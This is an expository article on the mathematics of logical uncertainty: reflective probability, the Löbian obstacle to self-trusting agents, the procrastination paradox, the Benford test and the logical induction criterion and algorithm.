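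Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the four authors spent most of the week showing that successive versions either could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. The surviving version came a day after the workshop was due to end. The first printed statement of the theorem mistakenly covered only sentences without the symbol Pr, so an assignment consisting entirely of 0s and 1s would have satisfied it trivially. A reader soon noticed the error, and the authors corrected the statement. The proof already covered the whole extended language, where sentences such as W rule out any such assignment. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records a talk Christiano gave on the result at Harvard that October.

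The draft concludes that Tarski's result is in a sense "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty". This fairly describes what the proof establishes about individual sentences. The situation is less favourable for general claims about all sentences, the kind an agent needs in order to trust a successor.

### Does it let an agent trust its successor?

Löb's theorem stopped the proof-seeking agent, so a natural test is whether the theorem has a probabilistic counterpart. One candidate is that any theory that proves "if Pr(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ" also proves φ. Armstrong showed in 2013 that this is false for any reasonable theory of probability. Let φ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A theory that can prove the negation of φ, and can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, can prove that Pr(φ) is below 0.9. It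 then proves "if Pr(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ", because the condition never holds, but it does not prove φ. This argument does not work with proof in place of probability, because by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

Armstrong took this to mean that identical probabilistic reasoners could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. Yudkowsky was more cautious when he announced the draft, writing that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. The draft lacked a version of P that a program could specify and a step-by-step account of how a self-modifying agent would use it to approve a rewrite.

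The draft already noted a further difficulty. The reasoner is certain of each instance of the reflection principle, but it cannot be certain of the principle as a general law. The reason is the liar sentence G. Let S be the statement that Pr is coherent and obeys the principle. If S holds, the earlier argument about P also applies to Pr. If Pr(G) were below 1, Pr would have to be certain of that, and so give G probability 1. So S implies that Pr(G) is 1, which makes G false. But the reasoner gives G probability 1, so it must give probability 0 to anything that implies G is false, including S, even though S is true of the reasoner.

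*reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves a result of this kind. The result came from an attempt to give P at least a little confidence in its own reflection principle, which repeated updating could then have increased, but updating cannot raise a probability of 0. This is a serious loss for the successor problem, because an agent that cannot foresee all of its successor's choices needs a general reason to trust the successor's beliefs, and a separate assurance for each belief it examines does not provide one.

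Fallenstein proposed a weaker principle that avoids this particular problem. It requires only that the reasoner's estimates of its own estimates be right on average, so a chance of having overestimated something can balance a chance of having underestimated it. A proof from December 2015 showed that some probability assignments satisfy this principle and also give probability 1 to satisfying it. The drawback is that such a reasoner may be quite unsure what its own probabilities are.

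The infinitesimal errors cause another problem. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is less than 1, so it is certain that, for some whole number n, Pr(G) falls short of 1 by more than 1/n. Yet it also rules out every n that one could name, because for each one it is certain that the shortfall is less than 1/n.

The procrastination paradox has the same pattern, since every agent is sure that someone will press the button but nobody presses it on any particular day. Fallenstein discussed the connection in a short technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic* (mentioned in MIRI's *New paper*, 2014). According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's logic is vulnerable to the paradox. The post demonstrates this in the related setting of reflective oracles, where each agent presses the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below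 1.

Suppose the probability that someone presses the button on day 5 or later were below 1. The probability of a press on day 6 or later would then also be below 1, so the agent on day 5 would press the button, and the first probability would be 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies to every day, so the oracle must always report that an eventual press is certain. But given that report, no agent has to press, so the oracle's reports are consistent with the button never being pressed. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which events in the far future make very little difference. Pressing the button very late would then be worth hardly more than never pressing it, so the certainty of an eventual press would no longer be a good reason to wait. This might be enough for practical purposes, but it restricts the agent's goals without fixing its faulty reasoning.

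### Caie, Campbell-Moore and the philosophers' alternatives

Philosophers were studying such sentences at about the same time for a different reason. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that they cast doubt on the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms. Nobody can obey the axioms and also be certain of exactly how strongly they believe the sentence "The probability of this sentence is less than 1/2". The standard arguments for the axioms, including the argument from bets that are sure to lose, need changes to cover such sentences, and Caie argued that the changed versions no longer require anyone to obey the axioms. Christiano and his co-authors instead kept the axioms and gave up a little self-knowledge.

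*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) argues against banning sentences that refer to their own probability. In its example, a politician named Smith remarks during a campaign that he puts little trust in whatever the country's next Prime Minister is saying that day. Smith does not know that he will be the next Prime Minister. His remark is ordinary, and it refers to itself only because of how the election turns out. A language that excluded every such remark would also exclude much of what people say about one another's beliefs, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something."

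Campbell-Moore's own proposal extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Kripke started with no truth values for any sentences and assigned them in stages. "Snow is white" gets a truth value first, then "'Snow is white' is true", and so on until further stages add nothing. The liar sentence never gets a truth value. Campbell-Moore applies a similar procedure to a collection of possible worlds with probabilities attached. Most sentences end up with a definite probability, but a paradoxical one may get only a range, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

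She also rewords the demand for self-knowledge. The original version requires you to be certain that the probability of φ is at least 1/2 whenever it is. Hers requires certainty only if it is *true*, in Kripke's sense, that the probability is at least 1/2. A paradoxical sentence never becomes true in that sense, so the demand does not apply to it and no contradiction follows.

For the 30% sentence, the 2013 construction gives exactly 0.3, which an agent can use in a calculation, while Campbell-Moore's gives a range from 0 to 1, which it can't act on. But Campbell-Moore observes that the 2013 construction badly fails a requirement named after the logician Haim Gaifman. The probability that *some* number has a property should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers 0 to n has it. For the shortfall in Pr(G), the probability that some number has the property is 1,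 but the probability that one of the numbers 0 to n has it is 0 for every n. Campbell-Moore's construction meets a suitable version of the requirement if the underlying probabilities do. This is an advantage for an agent that has to plan, because the 2013 construction's failure is also behind the endless procrastination.

Philosophers have not settled on a solution. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, responds to the argument from sure losses by suggesting that a person should not bet according to their degrees of belief in these cases. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgement about the probabilistic liar. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, give basic axioms for a probability symbol that applies to sentences containing the symbol itself, and call the field "wide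 open".

Two of their results bear on the successor problem. Their system includes a rule that lets one conclude, after proving φ, that φ has probability 1. They show that no consistent extension of the system can prove the general law that *everything* it proves has probability 1. Nor can one consistently add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Moving from truth to probability therefore does not by itself give a theory a general statement of its own reliability, even one saying only that what it proves has probability 1, not that it is true.

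### What P leaves undetermined

The existence proof gives no way to calculate any of P's values, and no program could calculate all of them. Suppose a program could compute a coherent P to any desired precision. We could run it on each sentence until the value was clearly above 0 or clearly below 1, and put the sentence in an "above 0" or "below 1" group accordingly. Every provable sentence would land in the "above 0" group and every refutable one in the "below 1" group, but logicians have proved that no program can separate provable from refutable sentences this way.

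A second objection, from an early reader, was that P is not definable in the original language. Pr is a new symbol that refers to P, and the draft contains no formula of arithmetic or set theory that defines P. The reader suspected that the authors had reintroduced Tarski's hierarchy without noticing, with P on the higher level.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post from late 2015 on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, largely answered this. It gives a formula defining a P and proves that this P obeys the reflection principle with respect to its own definition. One could compute this P with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* found that arithmetic cannot define certain probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's requirement, which ties them to the ordinary whole numbers. The two results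 are compatible because reflective assignments violate that requirement.

The formula first searches for a proof, in the original theory, that P cannot behave in some particular way. If it finds one, it makes P behave in exactly that way. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof, which allows the fixed-point argument to work. But it also means that the theory can prove almost nothing specific about P. The post acknowledges that this undermines the main reason for wanting a definable P, which was to let an agent reason concretely about its own beliefs. A commenter was less worried, thinking that an agent could learn about P by observing its values, provided it started with no firm false beliefs about them.

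A coherent P gives each possible value of the 87,653rd digit of π a probability of 0 or 1, so even a P that someone could compute would not help express uncertainty about that digit. For sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute, coherence and reflection rule out contradictions and large errors of self-description, but they do not favour sensible probabilities over foolish ones. Christiano noted that P gives some positive probability to the theory's own axioms being inconsistent, and he described the construction as a definition of truth, not of belief. The construction also does not ensure calibration. A reflective P could give probability 0.9 to each of a long list of unprovable statements, and describe those probabilities almost exactly, even if every statement were false.

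## What would count as good belief about unproved statements

Coherence and reflection still allow foolish beliefs, and there was no accepted theory of which beliefs were sensible. Researchers therefore listed properties that a good reasoner should have and tried to work out which of them one method could combine. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen such properties and trace many of them to statisticians and philosophers of the 1950s to 1990s. Seven had the most influence on later constructions.

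### Seven standards

The method should be computable, a requirement that goes back at least to Good in 1950. A program must be able to assign a probability to any statement and keep refining it. For example, given the code of another program that may run forever, it must assign a probability today to "this program will stop", though it may revise that probability tomorrow. A method that waits to see whether the program stops doesn't meet this requirement, because it may never give an answer.

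Haim Gaifman's 1964 work contributed the criterion of coherence in the limit, which requires the probabilities a reasoner would reach after thinking forever to agree with logic. For instance, PA proves neither "PA is consistent" nor its negation, but the final probabilities of the two statements must still add up to 1.

A reasoner can meet that standard and still be useless at every moment before the limit. Suppose a slow program will print a single number. A reasoner could give probability 1 to both "it will print 0" and "it will print 1", and correct these beliefs only when the program finishes. Approximate coherence forbids this, because it requires anyone who notices that the two statements exclude each other to give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, without waiting for the program to finish. Good proposed a weakened form of coherence for limited reasoners, and Hacking proposed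 another in 1967.

Also in 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage in effect asked that a reasoner learn statistical patterns. Without better information, a reasoner should give a statement a probability equal to the fraction of similar statements that are true. For example, it should give "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" a probability of one in ten.

Non-dogmatism rules out probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for statements that nobody has proved or refuted. A Bayesian who gave the Riemann hypothesis probability 0 in 1859 could never have raised that probability, whatever the evidence.

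Gaifman inductivity concerns universal claims, such as the claim that every number has some property. It requires the probability of such a claim to approach 1 as a reasoner checks more and more numbers and finds that they all have the property. "PA is consistent" is a universal claim because it means that no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1. A reasoner who checks the numbers one by one and never finds such a proof should approach certainty that PA is consistent.

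The last of the seven is resistance to betting losses. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that de Finetti's version is implausibly strict, because a reasoner fails it by betting on a digit of π against a bookmaker who has already computed that digit. Like Hacking, he wanted a weaker rule that a limited reasoner could satisfy, and logical induction later made such a rule precise.

### A theory built from random sentences

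*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) derives probabilities from a random process. For arithmetic, the process can start with the axioms of PA. It draws sentences at random without end, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already there. The probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ.

These probabilities are coherent. The process never keeps a contradiction, so contradictions have probability 0. A theorem cannot conflict with anything the process has kept, and an endless series of draws is sure to include it, so theorems have probability 1. The probabilities are also non-dogmatic, because any sentence that the axioms do not refute has some chance of being drawn first and therefore kept.

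No program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, but a program can search for a contradiction for a limited time, and search longer each time it repeats the whole experiment. Demski proved that the proportion of experiments that end up with φ rather than its negation converges to φ's probability.

Demski acknowledged that the prior fails Gaifman inductivity, since the probability of a universal claim need not approach 1 however many instances the reasoner sees. Christiano found that it also mishandles statistics. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, gives Christiano's example. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated statements are true. Each should then have a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each statement it meets until it has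 made about 10^99 of them false, the permitted 10%, and then has to make all the others true. This gives the right overall total, but statements with short descriptions tend to come up early, during the coin tosses, so the prior gives them a probability of only about 0.5, as if a short description were a reason to expect an exception to the trend.

The workshop also explored a less demanding form of coherence. Hahn describes a mathematician with finite memory who has beliefs about only a finite set of sentences. The mathematician must give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence uses no sentences outside the set, and can be unsure of anything that takes a longer proof.

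Christiano's 2014 report on non-omniscience, which MIRI announced in June (*New report*, 2014), offered a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them. According to its abstract, the main difficulty is loosening logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues think that, like Hacking's proposal, the report does not settle what to believe before a proof arrives.

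### The price of learning universal claims

Gaifman inductivity seems a modest thing to ask of a reasoner who learns from examples. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, worked out when it is possible. Let U be the claim that every number has some property, and let Eₙ be the claim that the first n numbers have it. Since U implies Eₙ,

P(U given Eₙ) = P(U) / P(Eₙ).

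This fraction approaches 1 under two conditions. P(U) must be above 0, which is a form of non-dogmatism, and P(Eₙ) must fall towards P(U) as n grows. The second condition is Gaifman's requirement, which Christiano's reflective P violates.

Non-dogmatism cannot require a positive probability for every unrefuted sentence without conflicting with Gaifman inductivity. PA does not refute "PA is inconsistent", so that sentence would have a positive probability, and "PA is consistent" could not have the probability of 1 that Gaifman inductivity requires. Gaifman and Snir (1982), who assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, had used the term "non-dogmatic" for this stronger rule. Hutter and colleagues replaced it with a weaker rule that, in arithmetic, requires a positive probability only for sentences that are true of the ordinary whole numbers. They proved that some probability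 assignments satisfy both the weaker rule and Gaifman's requirement.

Those probabilities exist, but no program can approximate them. This follows from a result that Demski and the mathematician Will Sawin obtained at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 (MIRI, 2014). They showed that if a reasoner has computable probabilities, satisfies some plausible coherence conditions and becomes certain of every true universal claim, it must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true statements of the form "for every x there is a y".

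A self-referential sentence shows where the conflict comes from. Let Pₜ(φ) be the probability that the reasoner's program gives φ on day t. Because the program is computable, arithmetic can describe it, and Gödel's encoding yields a sentence H equivalent to this:

For every k, there is a day t after day k on which Pₜ(H) is below 1/k.

1. Suppose H is false. Then for some k, the probability of H is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
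2. That is a true universal claim, and one can check each instance by running the program. By Gaifman inductivity, the reasoner becomes certain of it.
3. The claim contradicts H, so a reasoner with even weak coherence must let the probability of H fall to 0. But according to the claim, that probability never drops below 1/k. H therefore cannot be false.
4. Since H is true, its probability falls below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every later fraction, on later and later days. If the probability settles anywhere, it settles at 0.

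The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. A computable method therefore cannot simultaneously be Gaifman inductive, non-dogmatic and weakly coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a computable method that is fully coherent in the limit cannot be Gaifman inductive, even if it is dogmatic.

Logical induction gives up Gaifman inductivity. A logical inductor that reasons from PA can check proofs forever without finding a contradiction and never approach certainty that PA is consistent. There is some justification for this. The axioms of PA are also true of number systems that contain extra, infinitely large numbers, and a property can hold for every ordinary number but fail for one of the extra ones. A reasoner who knows only the axioms cannot prove that the ordinary numbers are the only ones. Demski similarly said that his own prior's caution fitted the semantics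 of first-order logic, though he still found it undesirable in other cases.

### The Benford test

The statistical standard is hard to make precise because it depends on which statements count as similar. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of estimating how likely it is that 3↑···↑3, with n arrows, begins with a 1. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. A second arrow repeats the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it.

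Probably nobody will ever know the first digit even for three arrows. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which says that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The frequency of a first digit of 1 is therefore log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. A method passes the Benford test if it works within a set time limit and the probabilities it gives to a first digit of 1 approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

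A programmer could pass by simply typing in 0.30103, so the paper also defines a general version. A method must find the right probability p for every sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks to fast programs like tosses of a biased coin. Suppose a program k bits long picks out some of the sentences. Among the first m that it picks, the share of true ones must differ from p by less than

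ck√(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. Tosses of a real coin would stay within such a margin.

The algorithm that passes this test works like a contest over each candidate probability. An opponent names a class of sentences that includes the one in question, and a defender of the candidate names another. The algorithm looks at the sentences in both classes that it has had time to prove or refute. The defender scores badly if the candidate is far from the share of these that are true, or if the defender's class takes a long program to describe. The algorithm outputs the candidate whose defender does best against the strongest opponent. For a sentence far along a coin-like sequence with frequency p, a defender of p can do well by naming the sequence itself, because no opponent can find a part of it with a very different frequency. If the candidate is some other number, the opponent wins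 by naming the sequence.

The result applies to the arrow numbers only if their first digits contain no pattern that a fast program could exploit. The absence of such a pattern seems likely but is unproved. The paper also leaves open whether the algorithm settles on any probability for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and whether any method can both pass the general test and converge to coherent probabilities.

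### Learning when the answers come late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats statistical patterns as a forecasting problem. A reasoner predicts whether the 10th digit of π is a 7, then the 100th, the 1,000th and so on. It learns each answer only when it has enough computing resources to calculate it, so the delay between prediction and answer grows without limit.

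Such delays break the usual method of choosing between forecasters, which is to compare their total errors. Suppose one fair coin decides a single outcome, a second coin decides the next 10, a third the next 100, and so on. Forecasters must predict a whole batch before they see how its coin landed. The best forecast is always 0.5. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has a higher expected error, but each new batch makes up about nine-tenths of all predictions so far. Whenever a coin lands heads, the gambler therefore has the lower average squared error, at most about 0.1 against the sensible forecaster's 0.25, and whenever one lands tails the sensible forecaster does, so the lead keeps changing forever.

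The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on preditions spaced far enough apart that the answer to each arrives before the next. This prevents a forecaster from recovering earlier losses through one lucky batch of predictions made before any answers arrive. If any available forecaster makes the best possible predictions on some sequence, EvOp eventually predicts equally well on that sequence. The paper calls its bounds on how long this takes "very, very weak". EvOp has no guarantee on sequences where every available forecaster is imperfect. The main proof also treats outcomes as random, so it does not address what the correct probability of a fixed digit is.

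### Logical patterns ahead of their proofs

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, made a version of approximate coherence exact. Their definition concerns sequences that a program can write out quickly, reaching the nth sentence in a time no greater than some fixed power of n. As n grows, an inductively coherent method must satisfy three conditions:

- The probability it gives a contradiction on day n approaches 0.
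- If each sentence in a quick sequence provably implies the next, the probability it gives the nth sentence on day n settles down.
- If three quick sequences provably contain exactly one true sentence at each position n, the probabilities it gives those three sentences on day n approach a total of 1.

Suppose two of the sequences in the third condition consist entirely of contradictions. Every sentence in the remaining sequence is then a theorem, and the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n must approach 1 as n grows. This holds even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially, so that the method's search for proofs may never catch up with the sequence. A method that is coherent only in the limit could wait until it had proved each sentence before assigning it a high probability.

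A modified form of Demski's process meets all three conditions. It draws random programs instead of random sentences and accepts or rejects everything a program prints as a single batch of claims. Some program prints the entire sequence of theorems, and with enough draws the process is almost sure to select it. Since theorems don't contradict any consistent set of claims, the process accepts the batch, and so accepts a pattern whose individual cases it has not proved.

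But inductive coherence covers only logical relations between sentences, not frequencies, so an inductively coherent method need not give the 10^100th digit of π a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented inductive coherence and EvOp as separate solutions to two halves of the problem. The techniques for one half did not seem to help with the other, and MIRI did not yet have an algorithm that could do both.

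## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

Within about six months, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, had one method for both halves of the problem, which MIRI announced as logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to meet only two of their seventeen standards, computability and resistance to betting losses, and then proved that ten others follow. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and require that no fast program trading at those prices can make unlimited money at limited risk.

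### Prices and proofs

The market offers a share for every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of PA. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If the price is 75 cents, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.75 and will buy or sell shares of φ at that price. In Levine's example of one program judging another, φ could be "the other program cooperates".

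Formally, a market is a sequence of daily price lists that a computer can calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues picture it as a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. The days separate what a reasoner believes now from what it could work out later. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when the sum contains sixteen ones. A reasoner who has not yet counted may enter 0.5 in today's column and correct it tomorrow.

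Proofs come from a separate program, the deductive process. By day n it has published a finite list of sentences, Dₙ, and it never withdraws any of them. It is like a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, but one whose shortest proof has a billion characters appears only on day one billion. A good market would price it close to $1 long before then.

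The framework uses worlds to value shares in sentences that the deductive process has not settled. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly. This requirement is so weak that, until the deductive process publishes something that rules it out, there is a plausible world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and a 3. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the list of theorems grows.

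In a world, a sentence that begins "for every number" or "there is a number" is a unit with no internal structure. The algorithm therefore receives its evidence in roughly the form "#92305 or #19666 is true", where the numbers are labels for such units. It has to find all the patterns of arithmetic from such statements. Labels could also stand for the pixels of a webcam picture, and the same market would then handle both logical and empirical uncertainty.

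*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which develops a rival framework, counts the lack of structure as a weakness. The market itself does not connect the claim that 5 has some property with the claim that some number has it, so the deductive process has to supply the connection as a theorem. The paper also objects that logical induction takes a theory such as PA as given and does not explain why anyone should trust it. Both points are correct. Logical induction describes what to believe about the consequences of a theory one has already accepted.

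### Traders and their net worth

A trader consists of one trading strategy for each day. The strategy for day n selects some sentences and gives a formula for each. The formula turns the market's prices through that day into a number of shares to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by numbers no smaller than 1.

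A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time no greater than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for mathematical convenience. With a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², the market would learn less but take less time to compute.

In one of their examples, a share of "1 + 1 = 2" trades at 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. A trader that can do some arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture as overpriced buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays $3.60 for the shares it buys and receives $1.13 for those it sells, so the order costs $2.47.

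The value of this order depends on the world. Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It is then ahead by $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but by only 53 cents if it is true, because it must pay $1 on the Goldbach share it sold. Before that day, some plausible world makes "1 + 1 = 2" false and the other two sentences true. In that world the trader's four shares are worthless and it owes $4, so it is down by $6.47. Its plausible net worth is the range of these figures, from the worst plausible world to the best.

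### What counts as exploiting a market

A trader exploits a market if its plausible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit, taking together all days and all the worlds plausible on each day. In symbols, let Tᵢ be the cash and shares that the trader acquires on day i, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) their total value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is plausible on day n }

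is bounded below and not bounded above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is a logical inductor. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues compressed the criterion into one line: for every efficient trader, if its lowest plausible worth is above minus infinity, its highest is below plus infinity.

The simplest failure is a market that keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose a trader buys one share each day and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. By then the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, which is the most it could have lost. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each one it has bought or goes on to buy. After 100 days it is $50 ahead. Its possible losses are bounded and its gains grow without limit, so the market is not a logical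 inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and its negation 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are always worth $10 and the trader is $5 ahead, even though neither sentence will ever be proved. If the trader can repeat the purchase every day, it exploits the market. The same strategy works for any two sentences if PA proves that at least one of them is true, though the profit becomes certain only when the deductive process outputs that fact.

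This kind of trade, known as arbitrage, requires no opinion about the sentences. One strategy in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If they differ by 10 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of the cheaper one and sells a tenth of a share of the more expensive one. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 1 cent without needing to know what φ means. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as an important difference from older methods of combining expert forecasts, in which each expert has to predict the world. Here a trader can contribute a single fact about how sentences relate to each other, and the market combines many such contributions.

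To exploit the market, a trader must have limited losses in every plausible world, but it needs unlimited gains in only *some* plausible worlds. Suppose the price of an unproved sentence sinks towards zero, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, however many shares it buys. If the deductive process never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all those shares pay, so the trader exploits the market even if it never receives a payout. A logical inductor therefore cannot let the price of a sentence converge to zero if the sentence is never refuted.

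### A weaker Dutch book argument

A Dutch book, in the sense of Ramsey and de Finetti, is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the logical induction criterion as a weaker version of the rule that a rational person never accepts a Dutch book. The weaker rule excludes only exploitation by a bookmaker that is a fast program and can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

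The criterion has to allow some losses. A trader's program can contain the 87,653rd digit of π as a constant, so it can buy the right share at 10 cents without calculating anything. For any finite list of mathematical facts, some fast trader has the whole list built in. A market that never lost money to any fast trader would have to be right about everything from the first day, which is logical omniscience again. The criterion therefore lets the market lose money to a trader with built-in facts, as long as the losses eventually stop growing.

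No program can contain an infinite list of separate facts, so a trader can keep winning forever only if it has a rule that keeps finding mispriced sentences. A market that meets the criterion therefore cannot forever overlook a pattern that a fast rule could exploit at limited risk. Most proofs of theorems about logical inductors describe such a rule and show that it would make money.

*Market Logic I*, a later post, questions how much support this gives to probability theory. In a logical inductor, the prices of a sentence S and its negation come to add up to $1 because every plausible world makes exactly one of them true. An earlier draft got the same result from a rule that let anyone exchange a fifth of a share in S plus a fifth of a share in its negation for 20 cents. If a full share in S costs 50 cents and one in its negation costs 45 cents, these fractional shares cost 19 cents together,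 and traders will buy them until the price reaches 20 cents. Both versions assume classical logic from the start, so the post concludes that the framework gives no independent reason to think that rational beliefs should approximate classical logic or classical probability.

According to the post, Sam Eisenstat has a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that either a sentence or its negation holds. In this version, the prices of S and "not S" need not add up to $1 unless one also assumes that one of the two is true. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Ramsey and de Finetti, who counted a loss as sure if it occurs in every classically possible case. Logical induction keeps their assumption of classical logic but no longer assumes that the bettor knows every theorem.

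### Why trades must be continuous in price

A trader's order can depend on today's prices, and the algorithm must choose today's prices based on the traders' orders. Without further restrictions, this circular problem may have no solution.

Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This trader gains at every possible price. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth $1. Otherwise, χ is false, and the trader has received at least 50 cents for a worthless share.

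Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the size of an order to vary continuously with prices, so that a very small change in price changes the order only very slightly. A trader can still come close to the strategy above. It can buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one share at any price from 51 cents up, and shift steadily from buying to selling in between, so that it does neither at 50 cents. Any continuous order for a sentence that is a purchase at one price and a sale at another must be zero at some price between them.

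In effect, traders see prices with limited precision, a concession much like the one in the reflection principle of 2013.

The restriction would achieve nothing if a trader could compute today's prices itself. The trader could then check whether the price of χ was below 50 cents and place a fixed order to buy or sell, which counts as continuous because it does not depend on the price. A logical inductor avoids this only because its prices take longer to compute than any efficient trader is allowed to run. No market whose prices can be computed in time polynomial in n can meet the criterion.

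Statisticians had met the same difficulty in forecasting. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) discusses an example by Philip Dawid in which each event happens if and only if the forecaster gave it a probability below 0.5. Every forecaster looks badly calibrated, because events given low probabilities always happen and the others never do. The paper's method produces forecasts that approach 0.5. An observer who could see which side of 0.5 each forecast was on would still find the bias, but one who can read the forecasts only to finite precision cannot.

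*Market Logic I* uses strategies that may return a range of orders at a given price, instead of continuous functions. A trader could then buy at any price below 3 cents and sell at any price above it, provided it accepted any order in between at exactly 3 cents. The proof that suitable prices exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which the 2013 construction also used to obtain self-consistent probabilities.

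### Putting every trader on a budget

To prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that computes the prices. The program has three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program always finishes within a number of steps polynomial in n, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. On day n, the algorithm runs each program it has reached on the list until the program's time limit expires. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the trader uses it that day. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades. The list includes every efficient trader, along with many useless ones.

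Without a limit, most of these traders would lose an unbounded amount of money, so Budgeter caps each trader's losses at b dollars. Each day, for every plausible world, it compares what the trader's order would lose with what remains of the trader's budget after its earlier trades. If the order would lose more than remains in any of these worlds, Budgeter scales it down so that its loss stays within the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is $5, and in the worst plausible world the trader is already down $3 and would lose another $4 today. Only $2 is left, so Budgeter halves the order. If on any earlier day the trader's unscaled orders would already have lost the full $5 in some plausible world, Budgeter stops the trader permanently.

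A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars trades the same way with a budget of b dollars as without one. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so it still exploits the market if its budget is large enough.

Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so TradingFirm runs every trader on every whole-dollar budget and adds up their orders. It gives trader number k on a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b), so trader 1 with $1 has a weight of 1/4 and trader 10 with $5 has a weight of 1/32,768. Garrabrant and colleagues call the resulting combined trader a "supertrader".

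The sum has infinitely many terms, but the program can calculate it. Trader k does not start until day k, so only n traders are active on day n. For each of them, budgets above a certain size have no effect, so the versions with those budgets place identical orders and the program can add their weights together.

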